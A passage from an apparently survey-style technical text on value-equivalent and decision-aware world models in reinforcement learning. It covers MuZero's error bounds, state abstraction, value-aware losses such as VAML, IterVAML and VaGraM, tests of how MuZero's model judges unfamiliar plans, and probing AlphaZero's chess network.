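The result is that the squared error is at most C times MuZero's expected loss, for some constant C. The proof also needs an assumption about smoothness, that the largest error in v is no more than g times the average error. From the published formulas one can calculate C for MuZero's Atari settings, where γ is 0.997, n is 10 and K is 5. Even with g close to 1, its lowest possible value, C is about 4,760. In practice the bound is therefore very loose, though it does establish that a loss of zero would mean a correct value for π. (When chance affects the rewards, even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because individual results vary around their average.)

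A model can be properly value equivalent for one policy without being so for all deterministic policies. The robot model that underestimates the chance of reaching the dock is properly value equivalent for driving forward, but it values turning back at about −4.3 instead of 0.8. A different error could have made turning back look better than driving forward, and the robot would then have failed even at deliveries. A low loss for the current policy does not rule this out. He et al. later tested how accurately trained MuZero models evaluate other policies.

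Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the set of policies by saving old ones. Their modified MuZero kept 128 past versions of its policy and value outputs and was trained to predict the values of those policies as well, with a correction because the current policy had collected the rewards. They trained both this version and an unmodified MuZero on 57 Atari games for 500 million frames each, with three runs per game.

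The change raised the median score relative to human players. In Grimm and colleagues' table of final results, the average score was higher in 32 games, lower in 21 and equal in 4, and a statistical test on the paired scores gave p = 0.044. They describe the improvement as small but significant. The gains were large in Seaquest, from 27,530 to 141,725, and in Road Runner, from 151,639 to 571,829, but the score in Wizard of Wor fell from 79,425 to 54,093. The improvement fits the theory, although the old policies all pursued the same reward as the current one, and an extra prediction task could also have helped by giving the network more to learn from.

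### State abstraction

Researchers were discarding detail from decision problems long before value equivalence. A state abstraction puts states into groups and treats each group as a single state, so that the agent has a smaller problem to solve. What it can safely ignore depends on what the states in a group are required to share. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised the earlier proposals into five kinds, from the strictest to the loosest. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one preserves:

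| States in a group share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the probabilities of moving to each group (bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy (Q*-irrelevance) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal policy, but the values may never settle |
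| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Suppose an action in one corridor always leads to a payoff of 5, while in another it leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. Bisimulation keeps the corridors separate because the action has different possible outcomes in each. Q*-irrelevance can merge them because the action's expected payoff is 5 in both. The loosest abstraction can merge two rooms where the best action is to go left, even if one room is worth 100 and the other 1. An agent outside the rooms then cannot tell which one is worth more.

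Bisimulation also depends on the reward, so it does not preserve every fact about the world. It can merge a red corridor with a blue one if the colour affects nothing the agent is rewarded for. A new task that rewards finding red corridors would require the agent to separate them again.

Walsh and colleagues studied this kind of reuse. Their method solves several source problems, finds the features that an abstraction needs in each, and gives the agent every feature needed in at least one of them to use in a new problem. In their example, an agent crosses a grid and can also change a colour or a counter, neither of which helps it cross. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, while the penalty for changing the counter is always the same.

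An abstraction that preserves the value of every action keeps the agent's position and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value can drop the colour. One that preserves only the best action keeps just the horizontal position, and planning with it fails in new versions of the grid. Walsh and colleagues guarantee that the first two succeed when the agent has seen many source problems drawn from the same distribution as the new one. They warn that the chosen features may not be enough when there are few source problems or the new problem is unusual. A grid that rewards one particular colour could be such a problem.

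Value equivalence overlaps with this work but does not replace it. If an agent stores one value for each group of states, it cannot distinguish two models that have the same probabilities of moving between groups. Grimm and colleagues therefore treat grouping as a special case, in which every function in V is constant within each group. Their principle also applies without groups, as when a neural network gives every state a slightly different value. Bisimulation helps to decide how an agent should represent its states, whereas proper value equivalence helps to decide which model to build on a given representation. MuZero has to learn the representation and the model at the same time.

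### Allowing for errors

No trained model satisfies these definitions exactly. In 2021, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues acknowledged that the theory did not yet deal with approximation, and they offered no guarantee for most sets of policies and functions. In *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022), Grimm, Barreto and Singh replaced the equations with a tolerance, ε. A model now qualifies if its result after k updates differs from the environment's by at most ε in every state.

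Small errors in single updates can add up over time. If each update is wrong by up to ε, later errors count for less because of the discount, and the total error in a policy's value is at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

provided that the tolerance covers the policy's own value function. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, a value can be wrong by up to 1. If this holds for every policy, the agent can lose up to twice as much by planning with the model, because the model may overrate the policy it selects by 1 and underrate the best one by 1. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the same ε allows values to be wrong by 33 and the agent to lose 67. The general formula for k updates has 1 − γᵏ in place of 1 − γ.

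The tolerance also affects how accurate a model is on values it was not trained on. Grimm and colleagues consider weighted sums of the training functions, with weights that add up to 1. If the sizes of the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to c, the error can be c times as large. Suppose a model has learned from two sets of values for A, B and C, the first 1, 3 and 2 and the second 1, 3 and 3. The values 1, 3 and 10 are 8 times the second set minus 7 times the first, so c is 15. If the model's rewards are correct, an error of 0.1 on the old values allows an error of 1.5 on the new ones. An exact model would have no error on the new values, but an approximate one becomes less reliable the further they lie from the old.

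The obvious remedy is to train on more functions, but a small model may lack the capacity to fit them all. In experiments with capacity-limited agents, Grimm and colleagues found cases where a model that was accurate for a few functions led to better performance than one that was less accurate for many. Training a small model for a wider range of goals can therefore reduce performance on its original goal.

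## Training a model on the errors that affect decisions

Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for a task, but engineers still need a loss that produces one. The usual loss penalizes errors in predicting the next state, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better decisions. But a model's predictions can improve without the agent collecting more reward, a problem that Lambert, Amos and colleagues called "objective mismatch" in a 2020 paper.

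Decision-aware model learning trains a model on the errors that affect decisions, instead of treating all prediction errors alike. To identify those errors, most methods use a value function, which the agent also has to learn.

### Three value-aware losses

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski introduced value-aware model learning, or VAML, in 2017. It compares the environment's transition probabilities, p, with the model's, p̂. For each state and action in the data, the loss is

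max over V in F of | Σ_{s′} (p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) |²

where F is a chosen class of possible value functions. The sum is the gap between the expected next value in the environment and in the model. Since nobody knows the right value function in advance, the loss uses whichever function in F makes this gap largest. A model with a small loss is then safe for every function in F.

The difficulty is choosing F. In the earlier example, an action leads to A or B with equal probability and the model always predicts C. If A, C and B are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and F contains only the function that equals the position, the gap is zero. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, one of them is 1 at A and B and 0 at C, so the gap is 1. If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the gap is 2, and only the true model has a loss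 of zero. The program also has to find the function in F with the largest gap each time the model changes, which takes a lot of computation if F is a class of neural networks.

For the second of these classes, the largest gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability. Here, half the probability moves from A to C and half from B to C, each over a distance of 1, so the total is 1. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with relating this distance to worst-case value error in 2018. The distance does not involve the reward, so a model trained to minimize it is barely task-shaped.

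In 2018, Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's current value estimate, V̂. The resulting method is iterative value-aware model learning, or IterVAML. For one recorded transition to a state x′, its loss is

( E[V̂(x̂)] − V̂(x′) )²

where x̂ is the next state that the model predicts, and the expectation averages over the model's predictions if it gives several. This is much cheaper, because it involves only one function and no search. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, add the same error for later steps of a rollout, since they found that getting one step right was not enough for good performance.

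The method is circular because it trains the model on a value function that is still wrong. If the first estimate gives every state a value of 0, every model has a loss of zero. In principle, the values still become correct if the agent refits the model to the current estimate, V̂, before using it for each Bellman update, provided that every fit is perfect and the rewards are correct. Each update then gives the same result as it would in the environment, because the model has to be right only about the V̂ being updated.

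In practice, fits are imperfect and both networks keep changing. If the agent reaches a state that V̂ values at 2, and V̂ also assigns 2 to a state the agent has never visited, the model can achieve zero loss by predicting the unvisited state. Its next prediction then starts from a state for which it has no data, and V̂'s value for that state may change arbitrarily as the network learns. Lovatto and colleagues (2020) and Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) both reported that IterVAML diverged in practice. The second group suspected that steep slopes in the value function were a major cause.

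Their alternative, VaGraM, keeps the prediction close to the state that actually followed. A small error in one coordinate changes the value by roughly the size of the error times the slope of the value function in that direction. VaGraM uses the slopes at x′ as weights:

Σ_j (∂V̂/∂x_j)² (x̂_j − x′_j)²

If the value rises by 2 per metre along the corridor and by 0.1 per metre across it, an error of half a metre gives a loss of 1 along the corridor and 0.0025 across it. Ordinary squared error would be 0.25 in both cases. Predicting an unvisited state with the same value as x′ now gives a loss of zero only if V̂ is flat in every direction in which the two states differ.

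VaGraM needs states with continuous coordinates and a value function with informative slopes. Before the agent finds any reward, V̂ may be flat everywhere, so the loss gives the model nothing to learn from. The loss also penalizes errors that cancel out. If one error raises the predicted value by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the prediction is still correct, but the loss is 2. Voelcker and colleagues later classed VaGraM as a weighted form of maximum likelihood and put a question mark beside its status as a decision-aware method.

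### Making the losses work with latent states

MuZero's value loss closely resembles IterVAML's, yet MuZero worked well while IterVAML was failing. For one predicted step, Voelcker and colleagues write it as

( V̂(x̂) − [r + γ V_target(x″)] )²

where r is the real reward received from x′, x″ is the real state after that, and V_target is a separate copy of the value network that supplies stable targets. MuZero uses this loss to train both the model and the value function. IterVAML's loss trains only the model, and the value function then learns from rollouts in that model.

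Voelcker and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of latent model to find out why their performance differed. They also added a self-prediction loss, which trains the model to predict the encoding of the next observation. They tested the methods on running tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid.

The latent model improved results with every loss function. Without it and the self-prediction loss, numerical errors stopped all eight IterVAML runs before they passed 100,000 steps. This suggests that the earlier failures came mostly from the model's design.

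Voelcker and colleagues also trained a baseline on self-prediction and rewards alone. Both value-aware losses clearly beat it on the humanoid, the hardest of the three robots, but neither was decisively better on the other two. With smaller networks, the MuZero loss consistently improved on the baseline on the two easier robots, while IterVAML did so less reliably. On the humanoid, no method with a small network beat random behaviour. These results fit the theory that choosing which errors to make matters most when the model cannot represent everything, though a model can be too small for the choice to help.

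### When chance affects the outcome

As in the corridor example, a single latent state can give MuZero the right expected value even when chance decides what happens next. Voelcker and colleagues proved that such a state exists if the states form one connected, bounded space and the value function is continuous. For example, if A and B are equally likely and have values of 1 and 3, some state must have a value of exactly 2. A deterministic model can predict that state, whereas a model trained to reproduce the whole distribution of next states, such as Dreamer's, has to be random in a random environment.

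The proof needs these conditions. If A and B were the only states, no state would have a value of 2. The proof shows only that a suitable model exists for one step and one value function. Training may not find that model, and self-prediction can lead training away from it. Suppose the encodings of the two outcomes are 0 and 2, and the value is the square of the encoding. The expected value is then 2, but self-prediction trains the model towards the average encoding, 1, which has a value of 1.

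Voelcker and colleagues also found a fault in how MuZero learns values. Suppose the environment moves to state A, worth 1, or state B, worth 3, with equal probability, and a perfect model samples the next state with the same probabilities. The model samples independently of the environment, so when it picks A, the environment has gone to B half the time. The training targets for both A and B are then a mixture of 1 and 3, and the loss pushes both values towards the average, 2. The value of the starting state is still correct, but an agent that could choose between A and B would have no reason to prefer B. The error grows with the spread of the next states' values, and more data does not remove it.

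Voelcker and colleagues tested this on 16 randomly generated problems with 50 states each. The agent made no decisions and only had to estimate values. In one version, each state led to its usual successor with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise to one of nine others. Limiting the rank of the model reduced its capacity, and a rank of 50 imposed no limit. The average value errors were:

| Rank | IterVAML | MuZero | Maximum likelihood |
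|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 5.14 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 4.32 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.26 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 2.51 | 0.003 |

IterVAML helped most at intermediate ranks. At rank 1, no loss could produce a useful model, and at rank 50, maximum likelihood did just as well because the model could represent every transition. MuZero's error stayed high even at rank 50. When Voelcker and colleagues kept MuZero's loss for the model but learned the values from the model's own rollouts, the results were almost identical to IterVAML's. MuZero's high error therefore came from its value learning, and the two losses train similar models.

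This evidence applies less directly to the original MuZero. Both the proof and the small problems involve models that predict random outcomes, whereas MuZero's dynamics function could assign a value of 2 to a separate latent state without changing the estimates for A and B. MuZero's full loss also includes a value error for the real current state, which would pull the estimates for A and B back towards 1 and 3.

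The humanoid experiment is closer to MuZero because it used deterministic latent models. Voelcker and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions. Small amounts did not hurt performance, but at the highest noise level the MuZero version's performance dropped to that of the baseline, while IterVAML's dropped less. The self-prediction loss also introduces an error under noise, but this error affected all the methods.

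Stochastic models cause a further problem if the loss compares one sampled prediction with one real outcome, without first averaging over the model's predictions. In the example, the true model's sampled value differs from the real one by 2 half the time, so its average squared error is 2. A false model that always predicts C, with a value of 2, is off by 1 every time, so it gets a lower loss of 1. Averaging the model's predicted values before squaring the difference, as IterVAML does, gives both models a loss of 1. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues returned to these losses in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025).

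### A setting with a guarantee

Researchers can prove that learning a latent model from costs leads to good decisions in one classical problem, linear quadratic Gaussian control. In this problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, the controller receives noisy linear measurements, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. A cost is a negative reward, so the controller tries to keep the average cost low. If it knows all the equations, the best policy is to estimate the state from past measurements and multiply the estimate by a fixed matrix.

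In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the controller does not know the dynamics. It takes random actions and records measurements and costs. Let h be a vector containing the recent measurements and actions. The method then works as follows:

1. It fits a quadratic function, hᵀNh + b, to the total cost of the next few steps, after subtracting the known cost of the actions.

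2. It factors the matrix N into MᵀM, which turns the prediction into ‖Mh‖² + b. The vector Mh becomes the latent state.

3. It learns how the latent state changes. One version does this by predicting the next latent state. The other, which resembles MuZero, predicts the cost that follows the next latent state.

4. It fits the cost of a single step to the latent state and calculates the best policy for the resulting model.

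With high probability, both versions find a policy whose average cost exceeds the optimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, where T is the length of the recording. Ten times as much data reduces this bound to roughly a tenth.

When Tian and colleagues analysed the version that resembles MuZero, they found a problem they call coordinate misalignment. The cost depends on the squared length of the latent state, which is 25 for both (3, 4) and (4, 3). When the method learns the current and next latent states from separate cost predictions, it may express them in different coordinates. If it does, the dynamics it derives from them will be wrong. They solve this by fitting a matrix that matches each predicted latent state to the encoding of the history that actually followed. They explain that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead.

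Learning from costs also takes more data than learning from measurements. Each step supplies several measured numbers, which depend linearly on the history, but only one cost, which depends on the history quadratically. With 100 numbers in the history, N has 5,050 separate entries to estimate. As the recording gets longer, the error shrinks at the same rate as in standard methods that learn from measurements, but it grows faster with the size of the problem.

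The guarantee assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, and this assumption matters for reusing the model. If the robot's corridor had lights whose colour never affected the cost, the assumption would fail, and the costs would contain no information about the colour. The theorem shows that when the assumption holds, costs can be enough to recover a complete model, with a latent state that keeps the whole state up to a change of coordinates.

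### Measuring the errors that matter

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, studied a small world where they knew exactly which facts were relevant. An agent in an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the agent's position, the key's position, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a fixed colour, a bit that flips at every step and two moving distractors.

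Wang and colleagues define decision-relevant prediction error as

(1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (x̂_{t,j} − x_{t,j})²

averaged over recorded rollouts of H = 10 steps. Here x_{t,j} is the jth number in the real state at step t, and x̂_{t,j} is the model's prediction of it. The weight w_j depends on how much the value changes when only that number changes, so it is zero for the six irrelevant numbers. Total error uses equal weights for all twelve.

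The experiment used 48 models made by adding random noise to the true transitions, in different amounts for the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and seven trained neural networks. The same kind of planner used each model to search up to four steps ahead. The planner had the true reward and a table of the exact value of every relevant state, so only the model's predictions could cause mistakes.

Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger error always went with less success. Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had noise only in the irrelevant numbers and reached the goal 97 per cent of the time. The second had most of its noise in the relevant numbers and reached it 37 per cent of the time.

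The planner never uses the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them cannot affect its choices. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the result is true by definition. The experiment is more informative about how errors in the relevant numbers affect success. The planner rounds positions to the nearest square, so success stayed at 97 per cent when the noise added at each step had a standard deviation of a tenth of a square. It fell to 85 per cent at a fifth and to 46 per cent at three tenths. Searching further ahead made these errors more harmful, because they accumulated along each imagined path.

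Wang and colleagues then changed the task but kept the environment the same. In the new task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal, and the other became a hazard. They compared a model with noise in the colour to one with noise in the flipping bit. The colour model had slightly lower total error, 0.310 against 0.333. Both had succeeded 97 per cent of the time in the original task, but in the new one the colour model fell to 82 per cent while the other stayed at 97. Wang and colleagues call this a reversal of the rankings, though the two models had been tied on the original task. The colour model already had its error then, but no test on that task could have revealed it.

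The results for the seven trained networks are less encouraging. Both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so the models with larger errors tended to do better, although seven models are too few to establish a trend. Five of them learned from the same amount of data, 20,000 transitions, with different training losses:

| Training loss | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
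|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all numbers | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
| Less weight on relevant numbers | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant numbers | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

Training only on the relevant numbers gave the smallest decision-relevant error but the worst planning. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor planning to the model's imagined rollouts drifting into states unlike its training data. Giving important events extra weight produced the best average, but its lead over equal weighting is within the margin of error.

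A small average error can also hide a single mistake that makes the agent fail. Another network was trained only on random movements, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the network predicted only a 0.19 probability that the agent was now carrying it, too low for the planner to predict that the door would open. The agent never reached the goal, even though the network's average error was small for every number that matters.

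Outside such a laboratory, researchers have to find out which facts are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights by learning a value function from a learned model and measuring how much its output changed with each number. This put 39 to 42 per cent of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting error measure had a correlation of −0.24 with success, no better than total error. The method has the same circularity as IterVAML, because finding out which errors matter requires a good value function, which was itself learned from a model.

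A rough guess about relevance may not be enough either. Among the 48 noisy models, decision-relevant error had a correlation of −0.98 with success, but wrongly counting the colour as relevant weakened it to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did not weaken the correlation, but only because Wang and colleagues had added noise to all six on a common scale. They have not tested the measure on images, in larger worlds, or with a planner that has to learn its own values.

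## How well MuZero's model judges unfamiliar plans

Grimm and colleagues' bound on MuZero's value errors covers only the policy MuZero is currently playing. But search is supposed to find better actions than the ones the agent already prefers, so the model also has to give roughly correct values for plans the agent has rarely or never carried out. Jinke He and colleagues trained a large number of MuZero agents to test whether the agents' models can do this.

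### Comparing the model with the real environment

They used three environments without randomness: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (in which the agent lands a spacecraft), and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, and saved each agent's network at several points in training.

To test a model, He and colleagues take a real state and a sequence of H actions. They carry out the actions in the environment and add up the discounted rewards, r. Then they feed the same actions to the model and add up the rewards it predicts, u. The value error is

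| Σₖ₌₀ᴴ⁻¹ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ₌₀ᴴ⁻¹ γᵏ uₖ |

The error for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would choose. If a model overrates one sequence by 1 and underrates another, equally likely one by 1, its error for the policy is zero. Value equivalence also allows such errors to cancel. Neither sum includes the value function's estimate of what happens after the last action, so the test covers only the latent states and predicted rewards.

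He and colleagues first tested the easiest case, the agent's own policy. The errors were close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even though no tested horizon exceeded the length of the rollouts used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data.

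Next, they compared likely and unlikely plans. From each sampled state, they tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. Cart Pole has 256 such sequences per state, because the agent can only push left or right. They ranked the sequences by their probability under the agent's policy and found that, in all three environments, the model's errors were larger for less probable sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy had become more deterministic.

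Most of those unlikely sequences are bad plans that a sensible agent would not follow, so the model's errors on them might not matter. He et al. therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent later learned. If a model gives a good policy the wrong value, searching deeper in that model will not help the agent discover it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

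### Searching without the policy prior

To see what the model could contribute without guidance from the policy prior, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior, a setup they call free search. They also replaced the value function's estimates at the end of each branch with random rollouts in the model. For comparison, they ran the same search with the true environment in place of the learned model.

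Without the policy prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search with the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored and enough simulations, search with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with that from searching with the true environment. In Breakout, it never beat the prior.

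Free search is a harsh test because its random rollouts consist largely of the unlikely actions on which the model is least accurate. In Lunar Lander, He and colleagues also ran the search up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained on 10-step rollouts. The complete failure shows that the model cannot support planning from scratch, which MuZero never has to do.

He and colleagues conclude that the policy prior directs the search to promising actions and also keeps it among actions for which the model is reasonably accurate. When they tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the paths that the search followed with the prior had smaller value errors than those it followed without it.

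They also speculate that MuZero succeeds with such a limited model because rolling the model forward gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies than estimating action values in one step, much as in TreeQN. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) contains some evidence for this. On unseen levels of Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, a Q-learning agent built to resemble MuZero scored 0.36. Adding a five-step value-equivalent model, without using it to plan, raised the score to 0.45. MuZero itself scored 0.50, so most of the gain came from learning the model.

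All of this evidence comes from small, deterministic problems. The latent state had only 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander. He and colleagues used none of the auxiliary losses that later systems add to MuZero, and they warn against applying their conclusions to those systems. They also did not test board games such as Go, where extra search had helped MuZero much more than in Atari.

### What planning contributes

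If the model is unreliable for plans that differ from the current policy, planning should help mainly by gradually improving that policy during training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues had already found roughly this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). They trained versions of MuZero that used full search for different purposes, on eight tasks that included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

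| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for the policy targets) | 46.7 |
| To compute policy targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and at test time | 100 |

During training, search improves the targets that the policy learns from and leads the agent to better situations, which become its training data. After training, most agents still perform well without search. When Hamrick and colleagues switched it off at test time, agents kept at least 87 per cent of their full score in six of the eight tasks. Scores fell to 55.5 per cent in Go and 32.6 per cent in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum.

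With 625 simulations per move, more than any of these agents had used in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the median score by only about 2 points. He and colleagues found a much larger advantage for the true environment. The results may differ because Hamrick and colleagues tested finished agents, whose policies may have left little to improve, and kept the value function in the search.

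They also tried breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Any amount of it made performance collapse, even when the search used the real simulator. In Sokoban the agent has five actions, so a search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This performed much worse than following the policy prior without search. Since the real simulator makes no prediction errors, the failure came from the value function, which was badly wrong about actions the policy seldom takes.

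Search without the policy prior failed both when He and colleagues used the learned model without the value function and when Hamrick and colleagues used a perfect model with the value function. A better model alone would therefore not end MuZero's reliance on the prior.

Unfamiliar environments cause similar problems. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Planning with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved.

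### Shaping by reward and shaping by data

These errors grow as actions become less likely, which suggests that they come from a shortage of data rather than from training the model for a single task. He and colleagues measured every error under the reward the agents had trained on. They never gave a model a new goal, so their results cannot show how much information it had discarded because the old goal did not need it.

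A goal can limit a model through its loss or its data. In shaping by reward, the loss determines what the model must represent. For example, the delivery robot's recordings contain the colour of the corridor lights, but MuZero's loss would not require the latent state to keep it. In shaping by data coverage, the behaviour policy, which collects the data, determines which situations the model can learn about. The same recordings contain little about the charging dock, so even a model trained on them to predict images would learn little about it.

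The remedies differ too. Training on images would make the robot's model retain the colour of the lights, but it would not teach the model about the dock. Exploration would teach it about the dock without requiring it to retain the colour.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) illustrates how training data can limit a world model. Models trained only on recordings of experts had much larger prediction errors at test time than models trained on data an agent collected itself. Experts show only a few ways of doing a task, so the agent more often reached states unlike any in the recordings and performed worse. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023), agents instead explored without any task reward before learning particular tasks. Agents that learned a model in both phases transferred their knowledge better than model-free agents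 did.

A model that predicts observations is also limited by its training data, but perhaps less than MuZero's is. He et al. suggest that predicting observations gives the network a richer training signal, which could help it generalize when data are scarce. If so, the same gap in the training data would harm MuZero's model more. They propose repeating their tests with other losses, which would measure this difference. Experimenters would also have to change the goal to measure what information the model discards because it is trained on reward.

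### The comparison that would separate them

An experiment on shaping by reward has to hold the data fixed:

1. Record one set of experience that covers the situations important for both an old goal and a new one.

2. Train two models of the same size on it, one to predict the old goal's rewards, values and good actions, and the other to predict observations.

3. Freeze both models, introduce the new reward, and compare how well the same planner does with each.

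The third step is awkward with MuZero because a reward function written in terms of positions or images cannot be applied directly to its latent states. The experimenters would have to train a small reward predictor on each model's frozen latent states, using the same labelled examples. They would also need new value estimates for the planner, or a search deep enough to work without them.

Comparing both agents with a third that lacked the earlier training would show whether either model had carried over anything useful. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues for such controls in general. It cites Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning, in which knowledge acquired without a reward did not show in behaviour until a reward made it useful.

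Several studies come close to this design. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* compared MuZero with and without a reconstruction loss on robot-arm tasks with unseen reward functions. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded on new tasks 26.5 per cent of the time without reconstruction and 25.0 per cent with it. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded 17.7 per cent of the time without reconstruction and 18.5 per cent with it. Reconstruction made almost no difference, but each agent had collected its own data while pursuing the training tasks, and neither knew the new reward in advance. The study lists biased data, task-specific training and the difficulty of discovering the new reward among the possible reasons for the weak transfer, but its results don't show which of these were responsible.

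*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) changed which losses train the encoder within one agent, a robot controller called MPAIL2 that infers its reward from demonstrations. The encoder normally learns without the reward and value losses. When those losses also trained it, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs and total successes fell by more than half. This suggests that a changing reward can damage a representation that depends on it. However, the robot collected data as it learned, so the two versions trained on different data.

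Chen, Wang and Li (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*. They mixed the 5 to 24 numbers describing each of four simulated robots with 64 randomly changing numbers that no action could affect. From each starting state, they ran a copy of the simulation for every candidate first action, followed by the same random actions, for 12 steps in total. Models trained with different prediction targets then had to pick the best first action for 16 new rewards. One model predicted the next observation. Another, trained on 32 other rewards, predicted values directly. Chen and colleagues' model predicted only how the outcomes of the actions differ from one another, which removes whatever the actions have in common. The table shows how often each model picked correctly.

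| Robot | Chance | Observations | Values | Differences between actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 25% | 99% | 100% |
| Reacher | 20% | 26% | 85% | 96% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 27% | 61% | 64% |
| Walker | 20% | 30% | 27% | 31% |

The value predictor beat the observation model on three of the four robots, even though the rewards were new to it. All the methods did badly on the fourth. But two features of the design favoured the value predictor. The observation model had to pass its predictions through a layer of only eight numbers, and irrelevant noise dominated what it was trained to predict. Also, because the 32 training rewards were random weighted sums of the same 24 or fewer numbers, every new reward was a weighted sum of the old ones. Under a fixed policy the same is true of the values, so the predictor had in effect already trained on the whole family of goals. MuZero trains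 on one reward per game, and Chen and colleagues did not test a value predictor trained that narrowly.

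## What AlphaZero and MuZero encode about their games

Researchers can test what an agent has learned by giving it a new reward or by examining its network. If a program trained only to win stores facts that winning does not require, some of its knowledge might still be useful for a different goal. Board games suit this kind of search. Human chess players have named many features of a position that they consider important, and researchers can look for these features in AlphaZero, which learned chess without seeing any human games.

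### Reading a fact from a network

To find out whether a network's activations contain some fact, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that takes the activations as input and tries to output the fact. The network itself stays fixed. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran positions from 100,000 human games through AlphaZero's chess network and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer produced. For each concept, such as the safety of the king, they fitted

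ĉ = w · z + b

where z contains the layer's numbers and ĉ is the probe's estimate of the concept's true score, c. A penalty on the weights, w, kept most of them at zero, so the probe could do little computing of its own. They judged it on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average score. If three positions have scores of 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0.

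A high r² proves little by itself, because AlphaZero receives the whole board as input. The network's layers cannot add information about the position, but they can put it into a form that a simple predictor can use. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and looked for an improvement over that baseline. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary targets.

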